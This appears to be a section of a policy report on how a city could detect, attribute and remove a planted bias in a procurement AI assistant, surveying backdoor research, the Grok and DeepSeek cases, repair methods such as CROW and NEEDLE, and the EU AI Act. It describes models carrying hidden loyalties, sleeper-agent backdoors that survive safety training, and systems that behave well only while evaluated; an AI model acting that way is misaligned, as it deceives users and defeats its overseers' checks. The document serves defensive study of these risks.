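For some kinds of model, no practical backdoor detector can exist. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. To anyone without the key, the model looks like an honestly trained one.

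More precisely, let D be any test that runs in a feasible amount of time. Then:

|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model)| ≈ 0

In the earlier notation, s equals f. Whatever the scanner reports, the chance of a backdoor stays where it was.

The guarantee covers any classifier if the examiner can only query the model. In that case, the examiner cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ. If the examiner also has the weights and training data, the guarantee covers only models trained by certain methods.

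Both versions assume that some mathematical problems have no fast solution, as much of modern cryptography does. They also assume that whoever plants the backdoor controls how the model is built, or at least the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that someone who can only add poisoned examples to the training data would probably leave detectable traces. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites an argument by Kaneko that an examiner with the weights can reconstruct any trigger a model can learn from such examples. The limit therefore matters most when the developer is dishonest or somebody has replaced the model file.

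The guarantee that a backdoor will stay hidden from an examiner who has the model's weights does not yet cover ordinary language models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the 2022 version applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes pretrained models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the guarantee to language models, but only if even honest developers scramble the finished model with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa call that approach "far from practical" in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

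Their own theorem is stronger in one way, because even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the examiner tell a backdoored model from a clean one. But it requires a network with a fixed random first layer, and the backdoor lets the planter make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which isn't a way to slant advice. The version for examiners who can only ask the model questions is much more general, and it would be unwise to assume that language models are safe from something similar.

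None of these results covers the purchasing assistant's bias, because it activates too often. An undetectable backdoor must almost never activate on ordinary inputs, since ordinary testing would otherwise expose it. The assistant's bias activates whenever a public buyer asks for a recommendation, and 605 answers per arm are enough to show the gap.

But V writes its own bids, and a bid could contain a secret key. An examiner can check for this by testing V's original files alongside retyped copies with the same facts.

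Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. That is a reason for the city to put more effort into checking where the model came from than into buying a third scanner.

### Evidence that somebody planted a bias

Once matched prompts have confirmed that the assistant favours V, the city will want to know whether somebody intended it. Five kinds of evidence can help answer that, but each could also have an innocent explanation, which the examiner should try to rule out.

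| Evidence | Why it suggests planting | How it could arise innocently |
|---|---|---|
| The bias is narrow | A careful planter trains the model not to show it elsewhere | The training data may describe V mainly as a government supplier |
| Somebody benefits and had access to training | That person had a motive and an opportunity | Almost any bias benefits somebody, and developers have access by definition |
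| Sibling models don't have the bias | Something in one training run introduced it | The same run may have included new, ordinary data |
| Training records show unusual examples | They can identify who supplied the examples and who approved them | The supplier may have copied V's advertising without any plan |
| An insider says it was deliberate | Only people can report a purpose | The witness may be mistaken, hold a grudge or want to shift the blame |

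A bias's narrowness is most informative when the examiner has tested close substitutes for the favored target, as Lamerton and Roger did with eight other politicians. Ordinary preferences are usually less specific than the loyalty they planted, so a model that favors V because of its reputation should also favor similar companies with similar reputations. A broad bias doesn't rule out deliberate planting, because careless planting can also produce one.

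Sibling models include earlier versions, the same model before fine-tuning and smaller models from the same developer. If the bias first appears in a particular version, the examiner knows which batch of data to ask about. A student model is a poor control because it can inherit a planted bias from its teacher.

A beneficiary proves much less than it seems to. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether 21 models from seven companies play down bad news about their makers. They asked the models to discuss 206 negative news stories and had other models score how favourable each answer was. Some models are kinder than others and some stories are milder, so the researchers separated these effects:

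score = μ + α_model + β_story + γ_judge + ν_prompt + θ × χ + error

Here μ is the overall average, and the next four terms adjust for the model, the story, the judge and the wording of the prompt. The value of χ is ½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ when it isn't. The coefficient θ is how much more favourable a company's models are about that company than about others. It would be 1 if they were entirely favourable about their maker and entirely unfavourable about others.

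| Maker | θ |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No significant effect |

In the first four cases, the company that benefits is obvious and controlled all of the training, but Finke and Casper can't say whether anyone intended the result. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or it might have used internal documents as training data without considering how flattering they were. A model that can identify its maker might also have developed the bias by itself. The newest models from these four companies showed the least bias, which could be due to progress, coincidence or a better ability to recognise tests.

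Testimony is easier to assess one claim at a time. A company's admission that somebody changed its product on purpose is fairly credible because it is embarrassing. Its claim that management didn't know serves its own interests, so it needs support from records or from people outside the company.

### Grok

Several of the best-documented cases of a biased assistant involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. None of them has been shown to be covert output manipulation, which requires a deliberate and undisclosed bias in the model itself.

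In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to disregard sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for making the change without approval. The change was deliberate and had clear beneficiaries, and a user couldn't have recognised it from one answer. But it was made in the prompt rather than in the model itself, and deleting the instruction reversed it.

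Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" was made to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, in a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The company also said that someone had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). This change was again in the prompt, and its effects were obvious.

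SpaceDaily reports that one user received a reply from Grok saying its creators had instructed it to raise the subject. An examiner shouldn't rely on such a statement alone, because models' explanations of their own behaviour are often made up. Here the company confirmed that there had been an instruction.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, which made later changes easier to trace. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive prompts and found that the answers had moved to the right on many of them. A business version without those prompts was more neutral, according to The Decoder. That is a sibling comparison, and it suggests that much of the tilt came from the instructions.

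The July 2025 case is harder to judge because no instruction explained it. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". The system prompt, which Grok would repeat on request, didn't mention Musk's views.

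xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had built it and looked up what the company or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. A note in the prompt also said that a fix to the underlying model was on its way, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025). So the cause was at least partly in the weights, where a planted loyalty would be.

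The details favour xAI's explanation. Willison reports that when asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom it supported, Grok compared both sides at length and did not search for Musk's posts. In another user's test, Grok looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". A bias that appears only when the model is asked for its own opinion looks more like confusion about identity than a planted preference. The search was also visible to anybody who opened the reasoning, which a competent person planting a bias would have avoided.

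*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites the case as a warning. In their summary of the paper, Kwon and colleagues write that, "whether deliberate or not", the case illustrates what an undisclosed loyalty could look like in a deployed system. That is fair, but the definition requires intent, and the public evidence doesn't show any. Training records could change this assessment.

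Researchers at Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, found a larger political bias in October 2026. They asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and insisted on a single name. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface, and that ChatGPT declines to recommend candidates. Grok's developer hadn't commented by publication.

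These percentages don't measure how slanted an ordinary answer would be, because a forced choice can turn a slight preference into nearly unanimous answers. They also don't show where the preference came from. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 races, which suggests that its searches and sources mattered a lot. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also found that some requests contained extra instructions the user couldn't see. An examiner would have to remove both the searches and the instructions before attributing the preference to the model's weights.

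### DeepSeek's insecure code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike found a bias in DeepSeek-R1 about as large as the purchasing assistant's. CrowdStrike combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no description and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

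That single comparison is weaker than it looks. Each description received 250 answers, and if the baseline had the same number, chance would produce a gap of at least 8.2 points about 3% of the time. Among 120 harmless descriptions, three or four would differ from the baseline by that much. The better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure. A language model scored the code and correctly identified vulnerable code in 91% of the 85 answers a person checked.

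CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, even though Beijing could benefit if its critics used weak software. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate these groups with something bad, and that this association also affected the code it wrote. As Finke and Casper note, DeepSeek's published policy says in general terms that it uses algorithms and human reviewers to reduce bias, but that doesn't explain this result.

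If CrowdStrike is right, the case does not meet the requirement that somebody planted the bias on purpose. A sharper test would compare groups that Beijing condemns with groups that almost everyone condemns. Sabotage aimed at China's critics should affect only the first, whereas a learned negative association should affect both. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State among its descriptions, so it may already have the data for this comparison.

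### Censorship in Chinese models

R1's refusals are more likely to be deliberate. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without any outside filter, so the behaviour must come from the model itself. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", which gives developers a reason to train this behaviour into their models.

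A refusal is not covert in the sense used here, because the user can see that the model has declined. The user may not know why, but can take the job elsewhere.

Slanted answers are different because they look ordinary to the reader. A model might leave a massacre out of a summary of a country's history, or describe a government's policy more warmly than it otherwise would. If the developer deliberately trained it to do this and didn't tell users, the behaviour meets all four tests. A general law about socialist values is not adequate disclosure to somebody in another country who downloads the model to summarise news.

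It is difficult to show that a particular slant came from such training. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly, and discusses how biases from the data can conflict with the guardrails that developers add. Chinese-language text written under censorship would slant a model's answers even if its developer did nothing more. Political topics about China ranked first in the comparison of Qwen2.5 before and after instruction training, so an examiner could put matched questions about China and other countries to both versions. A slant that appears only after instruction training would point to the developer's choices, and the examiner could then check the instruction data to see whether anyone had asked for it.

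## Removing a hidden bias or replacing the model

Once matched prompts confirm that the assistant favours V, the city can act without knowing who planted the bias, or whether anybody did. It can stop using the assistant, retrain it, filter its inputs and outputs, or compare its recommendations with those of independently built models. The city should save the evidence first, because retraining overwrites the weights and a supplier can swap a hosted model without notice.

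### Evidence to save first

The IT department should keep:

- the exact model files, including any add-on from fine-tuning, with a cryptographic hash of each
- the system prompt, the sampling settings and the version of the software that ran the model
- every test prompt and answer with its date, including the tests that found nothing
- the officers' past requests and the assistant's answers, which may mean turning off automatic deletion
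- the version history, showing where each file came from, who installed or changed it, and when
- contracts, invoices and messages from the supplier, and any fine-tuning data the city holds

Someone outside the department should hold a copy of the hashes, because an insider who altered the model could otherwise alter the hashes too. A customer of a hosted service can't copy the weights, so it should finish its tests and save the results before telling the supplier, unless a legal duty to report leaves no time. It should then ask the supplier in writing to preserve the model and its training records.

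The old requests also show which contracts the assistant advised on. The office can compare the bids for those contracts again by hand, starting with decisions it can still reverse.

### Replacing or restricting the model

Replacing the model has the advantage of not depending on a removal method working. If the bias first appeared in fine-tuning, the city can go back to the original model and lose only what the fine-tuning added. If the original has the bias too, the city needs a model from another developer. Either replacement has to pass the same matched-prompt test, since it could have been trained on the same web pages as the suspect model or on the suspect model's answers.

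An office that can't immediately stop using the assistant can restrict the information it receives. A program can replace the companies' names with "Bidder A" and "Bidder B" and strip out letterheads and references to procurement rules, which removes both the trigger and the name the bias favours. V's product names might still identify it, so the examiner should repeat the test with the program running. Filtering the answers is harder because a biased recommendation of V looks just like an unbiased one.

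### Cross-checking against other models

Asking several models and following the majority reduces a bias but does not remove it. Suppose the office gives evenly matched bids to the biased assistant and two clean models, and the models choose independently. Both clean models choose V 25% of the time. They split 50% of the time, and the assistant then decides for V in 58% of those cases, which adds 29 percentage points. V wins 54% of the votes, so half of the assistant's eight-point lean remains.

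Requiring all three assistants to agree is worse. All three recommend V in 14.5% of comparisons and W in 10.5%, so V gets 58% of the unanimous recommendations, the same share it would get if the office used only the biased assistant.

A model with a known bias shouldn't have a vote when models are used to cross-check each other. Cross-checking is more useful against biases that nobody has found yet, especially when one bid is clearly better and the clean models agree on it. It also records which model keeps dissenting and whom it favours. The models must be built independently, which rules out using two assistants that learned from the same teacher model.

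### When the developer plants the slant

Retraining makes sense if the assistant does something that no replacement can. The most relevant test of whether retraining works is *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, in which Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues ran over 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that slant a model's opinions. They assumed the attacker was the developer, so poisoned examples could make up 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning data. Most tests used Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open-weight model, and the topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI.

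Three of the five planting methods used the subject as the trigger, and the other two used particular words, such as "truck" or "honestly". Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative each answer was, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The unmodified model scored 0.13.

Negative slants were much easier to install than positive ones. For negative slants, the topic-triggered methods reached average scores of 0.21 to 0.48, and the word-triggered ones 0.17 to 0.22. The most positive result was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the unmodified model. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 was already positive about these subjects. They also found that it assigned lower probabilities to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, which would make the positive answers harder to learn.

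The scale probably explains part of the result too. A score of 0 means "no negativity", so a neutral answer and a glowing one can score the same. The result therefore doesn't show that a preference for V would be hard to plant, and the teacher model that learned to promote the fictional shop Gibble suggests it wouldn't be.

### CROW and CleanGen

Das and colleagues then tried two defences, neither of which requires the defender to know the trigger. CROW retrains the suspect model. It relies on the observation that activations usually change steadily from one layer to the next on clean inputs, but fluctuate when a trigger is present. CROW adds a penalty for abrupt changes to the ordinary training loss. In simplified form:

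loss = ordinary loss + α × Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁)]

Here hₗ is the list of activations at layer l, and cos is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. α sets the weight of the penalty. CROW also disturbs the inputs slightly during training so that the model becomes stable under small changes.

CleanGen leaves the weights alone and works while the model is writing. A second model, which the defender assumes is clean, calculates its own probability for each token. CleanGen looks at the ratio:

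r = P_suspect(token) / P_reference(token)

If r is suspiciously high, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model.

The table shows the results for negative slants, averaged over the three subjects and four levels of poisoning. The unmodified model scored 0.46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| How the slant was planted | Trigger | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW | MMLU after CleanGen |
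|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that GPT-4 wrote under a hidden instruction | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Training to prefer slanted answers to normal ones | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Several words that must occur together | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Words altered to share one internal representation | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

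The researchers conclude that both defences can mitigate the backdoors, but this overstates CROW's effect. On average, CROW had no effect against the strongest method (first row), and in some cases the slant grew. In one group of models, trained on examples that joined a normal answer to a slanted one, negativity about Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after CROW when all of the examples were poisoned.

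CROW removed some strong slants. Ordinary fine-tuning on only poisoned examples raised negativity about OpenAI to 0.58, and CROW lowered it to 0.10. But that model's MMLU score ended up at 0.30, and guessing would score about 0.25. A city that repaired its assistant this way might remove the bias but be left with a model too inaccurate to be worth using.

CleanGen brought results for every group close to those of the unmodified model, with almost no loss on MMLU. However, it keeps two models in memory at once, which doubles the computing required for as long as the office uses the assistant. CROW needs extra computing only during retraining.

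The test was also a best case for CleanGen, because the reference was the clean model that the researchers had modified to make the backdoored ones. An office that has the clean original could use it instead. CleanGen also looks for tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than the reference does. For the purchasing assistant, r is only 0.58/0.50, or 1.16, when it names V. If the limit were low enough to catch that, CleanGen would also replace a great many harmless tokens.

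### Safety training and newer methods

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a backdoor can survive the safety training developers use to make models behave well. According to the summary in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han et al., 2026), the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They persisted even when the models no longer wrote out that reasoning.

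More recent experiments confirm that training on clean examples is unreliable for removing backdoors. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, brief further training on clean text left the planted backdoors in place. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), two small models still had average attack success rates of 69% and 65% after clean fine-tuning.

Their own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly, but the defender must already know the trigger. It compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger, and treats the difference as a direction, b. The simplest edit stops a layer's output weights W from pushing activations in that direction:

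W_new = W − b bᵀ W

In one test, this edit removed most of the backdoor but raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse requests. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

The purchasing assistant would have a similar problem. The difference between its activations for public and private buyers includes everything it has learned about public procurement, so removing that difference could make it forget the rules a city has to follow.

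*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with the same aim and a chosen trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, apparently because both work through similar changes in the activations. The city could try this because it knows the backdoor's aim, which is all the method requires. It would plant a preference for V that depends on a nonsense word, then train that preference away.

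Knowing the aim does seem to be necessary. When the dummy backdoor produced insults and the unknown one made the model comply with harmful requests, removing the first barely affected the second. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports a more encouraging result. In one model, training away a backdoor that switched the text into German, or one that changed its capitalisation, also disabled another that switched it into French. But every trigger in that study was a string of three rare words, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore such strings. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried planting and removing a backdoor in a different kind of system, a retriever that finds documents for an AI agent, and neither version of the defence achieved its goal.

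Li and colleagues instead search for strings that make the model treat harmful requests as harmless. They identify the neurons that react most to these strings and shrink those neurons' weights, which affects about 0.1% of the network. The strings they found were mostly gibberish with little connection to the real triggers, but the repair also worked on the real triggers.

| Method | What the defender must know | Triggers tested | Planted behaviour | Attack success before and after |
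|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE (Kim and colleagues) | The trigger | Fixed words or phrases | An insult, a refusal or a secret key in code | 99% to 2% in one model and 5% in another |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | The aim | A random string, Shakespearean style, a sentence structure | Complying with harmful requests | 55–93% to 0–7% |
| Unlearning one backdoor to remove others (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*) | One trigger, which the defender can plant | Three rare words | A change of language, tone or capitals, or a fixed sentence | From near zero to almost no change; fixed sentences mostly survived |
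| Shrinking selected neurons (Li and colleagues) | The aim | Words and short phrases | Complying with harmful requests | 65% to 3% |

Three of these four papers also tested CROW, with very uneven results. Kim and colleagues found that CROW cut attack success to 5% in one model, which lost about 15% of its benchmark performance, but left attack success at 63% in another. In the tests by Iwahana and colleagues, attack success never fell below 75% with CROW.

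The newer methods do better on the backdoors they were built for, but nobody has shown that they can remove a slight preference. Most of the planted behaviours in the table are blatant, and a method that reduces a fixed insult from 99% of answers to 5% might not move V's share from 58% to 50%. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test their defence against an attacker who had prepared for it. If the city retrains its assistant, it should treat the result as a new, untested model.

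### Checking that the bias has gone

The examiner should repeat the matched-prompt test with new bids and new wording, because an assistant retrained on the old prompts may have learned to be fair only on those. For the same reason, whoever does the retraining shouldn't see the new prompts.

Testing only the known trigger isn't enough. Li and colleagues backdoored a Llama-2 model so that the trigger "Current year: 2024" made it comply with 66% of harmful requests. The fragment "t year: 2024" made it comply with 70%. At the purchasing office, the assistant might stop reacting to a city letterhead but still favour V when an officer mentions a tender deadline or writes from a government email address. The new test should include signs of a public buyer that weren't used in the repair.

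A repair can also overcorrect a bias. After repair with CROW, some of the models Das and colleagues had trained to be positive became more negative than the unmodified model. The examiner should therefore check whether the assistant now favours W, and whether it still gives competent advice and refuses harmful requests.

The size of the test limits what a good result can prove. If the repaired assistant names V equally often in 605 answers for public buyers and 605 for private buyers, the true gap could still be more than five percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to two points takes about 4,800 answers for each group.

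Even then, the result covers only the companies and conditions tested. Someone who planted a preference for V could also have planted another that depends on a different product or a later date. Retraining aimed at V may not remove the second preference, so a purchasing office has good reason to replace the model if it can find another that does the job.

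## Covert manipulation under European Union law

Retraining or replacing the assistant stops it favouring V, but the city may also want to know whether anybody broke the law. The first EU law to check is the AI Act, which bans AI systems that manipulate people into significantly harmful decisions (Article 5(1)(a)). The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, so the city might not have to prove that somebody planted the bias. But it would have to show significant harm, which is difficult when the bias only tips the choice between two equally good bids.

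The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission explains how it interprets the ban in its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The "digital omnibus", which the European Parliament and Council adopted as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed other parts of the Act but left this ban in force.

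### What the ban requires

All of these conditions must hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. They become appreciably less able to make an informed choice, and so decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
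4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's guidelines add that a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this as a fifth condition. The Act already requires these causal links, so the guidelines mainly clarify how strong the evidence for them must be.

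### Who supplied or used the system

The Commission's guidelines deal with providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A provider outside the EU is also covered if people use the system's output in the EU. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The city is the deployer of the purchasing assistant, and its officers are not deployers because they act under the city's control.

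Free and open-source systems are normally exempt from the Act, but not from Article 5. However, the Article 5 ban covers AI systems, and according to the Act's recitals, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A developer that published only the weights of an assistant could therefore argue that it never placed a system on the market.

If the city's IT department built the assistant from those weights, the city may be the provider as well as the deployer. The Commission gives the example of a public authority that develops a scoring system and puts it into service for its own use.

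The ban doesn't apply to an outsider who published slanted web pages or slipped 25 examples into a dataset, because that person supplied training material, not an AI system. It also doesn't apply to V if V only paid for the poisoning.

The AI Act doesn't apply to researchers who build models with planted backdoors for testing, as long as they keep the models in the laboratory. This exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a researcher who gave a biased assistant to procurement officers to use in their work couldn't rely on it.

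### The technique

Most of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are sounds and images too faint or brief for people to notice. A written recommendation is unlike these but closer to another example, "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. The assistant does this if it stresses V's early delivery and leaves out W's longer warranty.

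The other two categories, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, fit better. The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that are designed or objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Everything the assistant states about V may be true, but the Commission cites a consumer case in which the Court of Justice held that accurate information can mislead, depending on how it is presented.

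Ordinary persuasion remains legal, but the Commission expects a persuader to be open about the system's objectives and to give people the information they need to judge for themselves. An assistant that presents itself as neutral while favouring V does neither, which weakens any argument by the developer that its product recommendations are ordinary persuasion.

The guidelines also discuss a system that learns to recognise an evaluation, behaves well until it ends and then resumes its unwanted behaviour. The Commission calls this deception "particularly dangerous" because it defeats human oversight. A model trained to hide its preference for V from examiners would match this example closely, though a backdoor that stays inactive only because nobody tested its trigger isn't quite the same.

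### Why intent isn't required

Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so an unintended effect satisfies that condition. The article's word "purposefully" is harder to reconcile with an unintended bias, but the Commission applies the word to systems that learned to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback that rewarded manipulation. It cites Carroll and colleagues on how this happens.

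A court could disagree and hold that a technique is purposefully manipulative only if a person has that purpose, especially since the Commission says that authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly. An authority could rely on deception instead, although it is unclear whether "purposefully" also applies to "deceptive" in the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".

If the Commission's reading is right, the ban can cover accidental bias, which falls outside this report's definition of covert output manipulation. The ban also requires significant harm, which the definition does not. For example, secretly training a health ministry's assistant to steer smokers towards quitting would meet the definition, but the guidelines place a very similar chatbot outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and users' health improves.

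### Incidental effects and preventive measures

Because the ban applies regardless of intent, the guidelines limit providers' responsibility for odd model behaviour. They exclude incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Hallucinations may also fall outside the ban if the provider tells users about the system's limits, builds in safeguards and keeps the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

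The Commission recommends clear disclosure, user controls, compliance with other laws and good industry practice. For hidden bias, these measures would sensibly include provenance records for training data and matched-prompt tests on the system's intended tasks. They wouldn't excuse a developer who planted the preference for V, because a deliberate bias isn't incidental. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't help either, since officers couldn't learn from it which way the answers lean.

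A developer has a better defence if an outsider poisoned its data. The Commission disregards harm from outside factors that a provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as a user's depression over events in their private life. Data poisoning is harder to call unforeseeable, because researchers have warned about it for years. But some poisoned data gets past reviewers who know exactly what to look for, so a developer that ran the best available checks could argue that it took appropriate measures. A developer that bought unlabelled data and never tested the resulting model would have a much weaker case.

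### Whether eight percentage points is a material distortion

The Commission borrows from consumer law to interpret this condition. An authority asks whether the technique is likely to affect the decision of an average member of the targeted group, and doesn't have to prove that any particular decision changed. The consumer-law test isn't statistical, so no fixed percentage of people has to be affected. If the average person isn't a suitable benchmark, for instance because the manipulation is personalised, the authority can look at specific individuals.

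Whether the purchasing assistant meets this test depends on what a court measures. According to the guidelines, an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. No officer knows about the preference for V, so none of them has this understanding.

But the Commission also requires a substantial impact, and by the earlier estimate only about 260 purchases change in 10,000 comparisons, or 2.6%. An average procurement officer also has both bids and is employed to compare them. An authority would have a stronger case with records showing that officers ranked W first, consulted the assistant and then bought from V.

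### Significant harm

The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It weighs the harm's severity, scale, cumulative effects, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. But it says the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case", which makes it difficult to build a case from many small losses.

When V and W make equally good bids, the city loses nothing by choosing V. Suppose instead that V's bid is slightly worse and each of the 260 changed purchases costs an office an extra €2,000. The total loss is €520,000 a year, but the average across about 830 offices is only about €630.

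W's loss is more concentrated. If W was the rival bidder every time and each order was worth €20,000, it would lose €5.2 million in sales. It isn't clear that this loss counts, because the ban covers harm to "another person" and the Act doesn't say whether that includes a company. The Commission mostly writes about individuals and describes the ban as protecting "any natural person". W's owners and employees could argue that the loss harmed them, but that adds a step to the causal argument.

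The same eight-point bias could meet the threshold in investment advice. If an assistant recommended a bad investment to 80 more savers per thousand, and a third of those recommendations changed the saver's decision, about 26 people would lose money. A loss of €20,000 each would probably be significant under any interpretation.

### A slight political lean

If a chatbot with a million users caused 1% of them to switch candidates, those 10,000 votes could decide a close election. Yet none of the voters would necessarily have lost money or suffered physical or psychological harm.

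The guidelines provide arguments for applying the ban anyway. Their account of impaired decision-making includes the formation of opinions and beliefs, and they describe democracy as one of the values the Act protects. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider systemic and indirect effects as well as immediate ones.

The arguments against applying the ban are stronger. The Commission treats harm to society mainly as something that can compound the listed harms to people, not as a substitute for them. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that political targeting could have a "significant effect" on citizens, the test in one part of data protection law, without causing them significant harm. A slight political lean therefore probably falls outside the ban, even if the developer planted it. A chatbot that gave one party's supporters the wrong polling date would be more likely to be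 covered, because each person who missed the vote would have suffered an identifiable loss.

### The three actors

| Condition | Developer who planted the bias | Outsider who poisoned the data | City that didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market or use | Yes for a complete assistant; arguable for weights alone | No | Yes |
| Technique | Yes, by design | In the assistant, which the outsider neither supplies nor uses | Yes, whatever the city knew |
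| Material distortion | Arguable | Arguable, but the ban doesn't reach the outsider | Arguable |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for evenly matched bids | The same | The same |
| Causal link | Easier to show, because the developer meant to change decisions | Traceable only if records identify the poisoned data | Weak while the city couldn't have foreseen the harm |
| Likely result | Outside the ban for desks, inside it if people suffer large losses | Outside the ban, but perhaps liable under other laws | Outside the ban, at least until it learns of the bias |

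Once a matched-prompt test confirms the bias, the city can foresee that officers will make distorted choices. If it keeps using the assistant without precautions, it can no longer say that it had no reason to act. In the same guidelines, the Commission takes a similar view of companies that know their systems unlawfully discriminate against poor people and don't correct them. Hiding the bidders' names from the assistant, or having officers rank the bids before consulting it, would be evidence that the city took the finding seriously.

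A state that plants a bias in an AI model can't automatically rely on the AI Act's national security exemption. The exemption covers only systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover an assistant that also gives civilian advice.

### Is the ban too hard to enforce?

On one view, the ban covers hidden bias well. The authority doesn't have to prove that somebody planted the bias, which is often impossible without the developer's records. It also doesn't have to wait for anyone to suffer harm, and the guidelines allow it to consider a system's opacity when it assesses causation.

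On the other view, the ban covers more than an authority could prove. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold for applying it as high, with "some highly subjective elements". With 605 answers per arm, an examiner can show that the assistant favours V, but not how officers respond. Even measuring their response would not prove significant harm. The developer also has most of the evidence about what it tested and could have foreseen.

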